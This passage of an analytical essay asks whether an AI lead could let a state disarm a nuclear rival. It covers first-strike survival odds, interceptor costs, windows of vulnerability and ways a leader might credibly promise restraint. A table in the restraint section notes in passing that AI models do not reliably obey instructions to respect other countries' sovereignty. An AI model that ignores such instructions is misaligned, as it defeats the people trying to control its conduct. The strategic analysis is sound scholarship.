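Kristensen and Korda estimate in *World nuclear forces* (2026) that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave about 30. The interview summary *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) also considers a 95 percent loss and concludes that the remaining 5 percent could still do vast damage to the United States.

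The attacker could also try to shoot down the surviving warheads. The table uses an assumed interception rate of 90 percent, which is far better than any existing system could achieve against a large attack.

| Share of the 600 warheads destroyed | Average number that survive | Average number that get past the defences | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 95% | 30 | 3 | 5% |
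| 99% | 6 | 0.6 | 55% |
| 99.9% | 0.6 | 0.06 | 94% |

The last column assumes that the rival fires everything it has left and that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'. Real failures would probably come in groups, since one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Destroying 99 percent on average could mean a 90 percent chance of destroying everything and a 10 percent chance of missing 60 warheads. Without a real test, the attacker couldn't tell how likely the second outcome was.

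The table may still overstate how safe China is today. Kristensen and Korda think China keeps the vast majority of its warheads in storage, separate from their missiles, and has perhaps 34 deployed. A surprise attack on the storage sites would have to hit far fewer than 600 targets.

Even a small chance of retaliation has a large effect on bargaining. Suppose losing cities would cost the leading state ten times what the disputed prize is worth. The 6 percent chance of retaliation in the last row then adds about 0.58 to that state's expected cost of war. This raises the most the weaker state could keep after the extreme shift in the earlier example from 0.07 of the prize to 0.65, close to the 0.7 it held originally. How much it kept would depend on which side was more willing to risk war, as in Fearon's auction.

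Some strategists think a first strike can be useful even if it is imperfect. Winter-Levy describes a view called damage limitation, which holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. This view has long been part of US policy. A government that thinks this way might make bolder threats if AI improved its odds of limiting the damage, even if it could never disarm its rival completely.

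### The case for a decisive advantage

People who expect a decisive advantage usually argue that AI may keep speeding up its own development. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's forecast that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if nobody slows down. The side in the lead might then find its rival's submarines by a method nobody has yet imagined, while the rival's countermeasures were decades out of date.

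The formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and assumes that the first state to get AGI dominates its rival completely, with no credible threat of retaliation. For comparison, it also gives a rule for an ordinary nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attempt. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

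$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

If retaliation would do a hundred times as much harm as the prize is worth, the strike needs at least a 99 percent chance of success to be worthwhile, even if the attempt has no other downside. The dispute over decisive advantage is largely about whether AI could raise π that high, which can't be determined from a model that assumes complete domination.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that deterrence has survived because a disarming strike, though physically possible, requires equipment that costs too much. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, building interceptors would become worthwhile.

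Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by about 90%. The country leading in AI could then afford large fleets of radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Accurate, low-yield warheads might reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which could weaken political leaders' moral objections to launching one.

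Pimpale bases his estimate of the fall in cost partly on the financial accounts of two rocket companies. Research and administration, the work AI could most easily take over, make up roughly half to two-thirds of their spending. Even if AI did all of that work for free, the companies would still have to cut their other costs by more than two-thirds to reach a tenth of the original total. Pimpale argues that parts could also become much cheaper, since the materials in a satellite's $100,000 star tracker may cost only a few thousand dollars. His list of requirements for a successful strike leaves out the smuggled and hidden weapons that Fearon describes.

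His scenario is also too slow and visible to be a fait accompli. A rival would see the satellites and interceptors going up and would have years to respond. Pimpale warns that the rival's best chance of closing the gap, by sabotage or even by attacking data centres, would come early. A decisive advantage of this kind would therefore give the rival a strong motive for preventive war and the time to start one.

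Some proponents expect AI to make nuclear weapons less relevant, rather than neutralize them, by giving the leading country unbeatable economic power or influence over people abroad. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of pressure may appear, but notes that the United States and South Korea together have a thousand times North Korea's economic power and still can't force it to give way on what it cares about most.

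### Why quick victories are rare

Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* warns that aggressors often expect a new technology to bring a quick and easy victory, and are often wrong. Germany relied on its railways and industry in 1914. In 1941 it was so confident of beating the Soviet Union quickly that it sent soldiers deep into Russia without winter coats. The United States expected helicopters and bombing to defeat the Viet Cong.

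These examples don't show how often such hopes fail, because the commentary mostly picks failures. It concedes that rapid victories happen, and Prussia's defeat of Austria in 1866 was one. Also, none of the failed attackers had a technological lead as large as the one AI might bring.

In an essay for Perry World House, Alex Weisiger gives reasons to expect the pattern to continue. In war, a competent enemy avoids being predictable, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940 was a gamble that could have ended with the attacking army surrounded. An AGI might have found the best plan available, but that plan would still have been risky. New weapons also lead the other side to develop defences, as drones have in Ukraine, so an army using AGI would constantly need new ones. Winning battles might not bring political control either, as the United States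 found in Afghanistan and Iraq.

Weisiger's points about supply and adaptation apply better to a long conventional war than to a nuclear first strike, which might be over in hours. The tendency to overrate new weapons is relevant to both. Because of it, a state with an AI lead would probably overestimate its chance of a decisive victory, and it may attack as a result.

### When AI moves faster than a rival can adapt

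Winter-Levy and Lalwani take the possibility of a very fast takeoff seriously. They argue that its effect depends on whether AI turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt its nuclear forces. If it does, a window of vulnerability opens. Something similar may have happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy became quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, although never good enough for a disarming strike.

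A rival might not know that its nuclear forces had become vulnerable. It would notice if the leading state covered the ocean with sensors, but it might miss a sudden improvement in how AI analysed data that state already collected. The leading state would also need time to test the system and learn to trust it. A president who was told that AI had found every Chinese warhead would still risk American cities by ordering a strike, because the claim could be wrong. The United States didn't launch such a strike while it had a nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, even though the risk to its own cities was much smaller then.

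The defender's most thorough repairs would take far longer than a few months. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that work on the first of a new class of American missile submarines began in 2020 and was due to finish in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade.

A frightened government would therefore turn to measures it could take quickly, many of them dangerous. It could scatter its missile trucks and drive them faster, which makes accidents more likely. It could give junior commanders the authority to launch missiles, in case an attack cut them off from the capital. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that the government might adopt launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A false alarm could then start a nuclear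 war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers in this position to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

China could move its stored warheads onto missiles, which would make them harder to destroy in a surprise attack. But the United States might see this as preparation for a Chinese attack, especially during a crisis.

Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to launch their own weapons. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side expects the other to strike first.

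The claim about reaction time is weakest against a nuclear-armed state, which already has its missiles and can launch them within minutes. The certainty of retaliation normally restrains such a state, but less so if it believes it is about to lose its weapons anyway.

### Whether the leader could promise restraint

The leader could try to reduce this fear. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to destroy them as independent states, which they call "trampling". This is an extreme form of the commitment problem.

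They identify two obstacles. A penalty that seems large today might mean little to a state that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. The state's intentions could also change, because new leaders take over or power changes the old ones. In their model, a promise backed by a penalty restrains an aggressive government only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't work, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would also spend it to avoid an attack in the meantime.

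A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether the United States will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would then gain it, and a 50 percent chance that the United States would use it to trample the rival. The overall chance of being trampled is then 12.5 percent. If being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war, the rival attacks when that chance is above 10 percent. Lowering only the last estimate to 35 percent would reduce the overall chance to 8.75 percent, and the rival would not attack.

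Few of the measures that Patell and Guest discuss would be ready if the shift took only months. They give a development time only for the special hardware, so the other answers in the table are inferences from their descriptions.

| Measure | Ready within months? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public pledges | Yes | Promises cost little to make |
| Instructions for AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | Yes, as a signal | Models don't reliably obey, and rivals can't easily check |
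| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Yes | People can change or leave |
| More power for Congress over first strikes | Doubtful, since similar bills have failed | A short attack without soldiers might escape the law |
| Placing AI chips abroad, where the host could seize them if the United States broke its promise | Perhaps, with existing chips | The United States might take them back by force |
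| Hardware that prevents AI from having certain dangerous abilities | No, it may take several years | Ordinary research could still lead to weapons |
| Weapons that work only in defence | No | Either side might fool the sensors |
| Automatic loss of the leader's own key assets after it strikes first | No | A false signal could set it off |

If power shifted within months, the United States would have time mostly for pledges, appointments and rules that a later government could reverse. These might reassure a rival that doubted the danger, as in the example, but probably not one that had just watched the United States make an enormous leap. The stronger measures would have to be in place before the leap began.

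Patell and Guest warn that preparing new rules early for weapons developed with AI might suggest to rivals that such weapons were coming. A government that relied on surprise would have to avoid such signals, and so would lose its best chance to reassure its rivals.

They also point out that the promise may not have to last forever. A rival that expects to catch up in three years needs to trust the promise only until then. But if the leader also expects the rival to catch up, it has a reason to use its advantage while it lasts.
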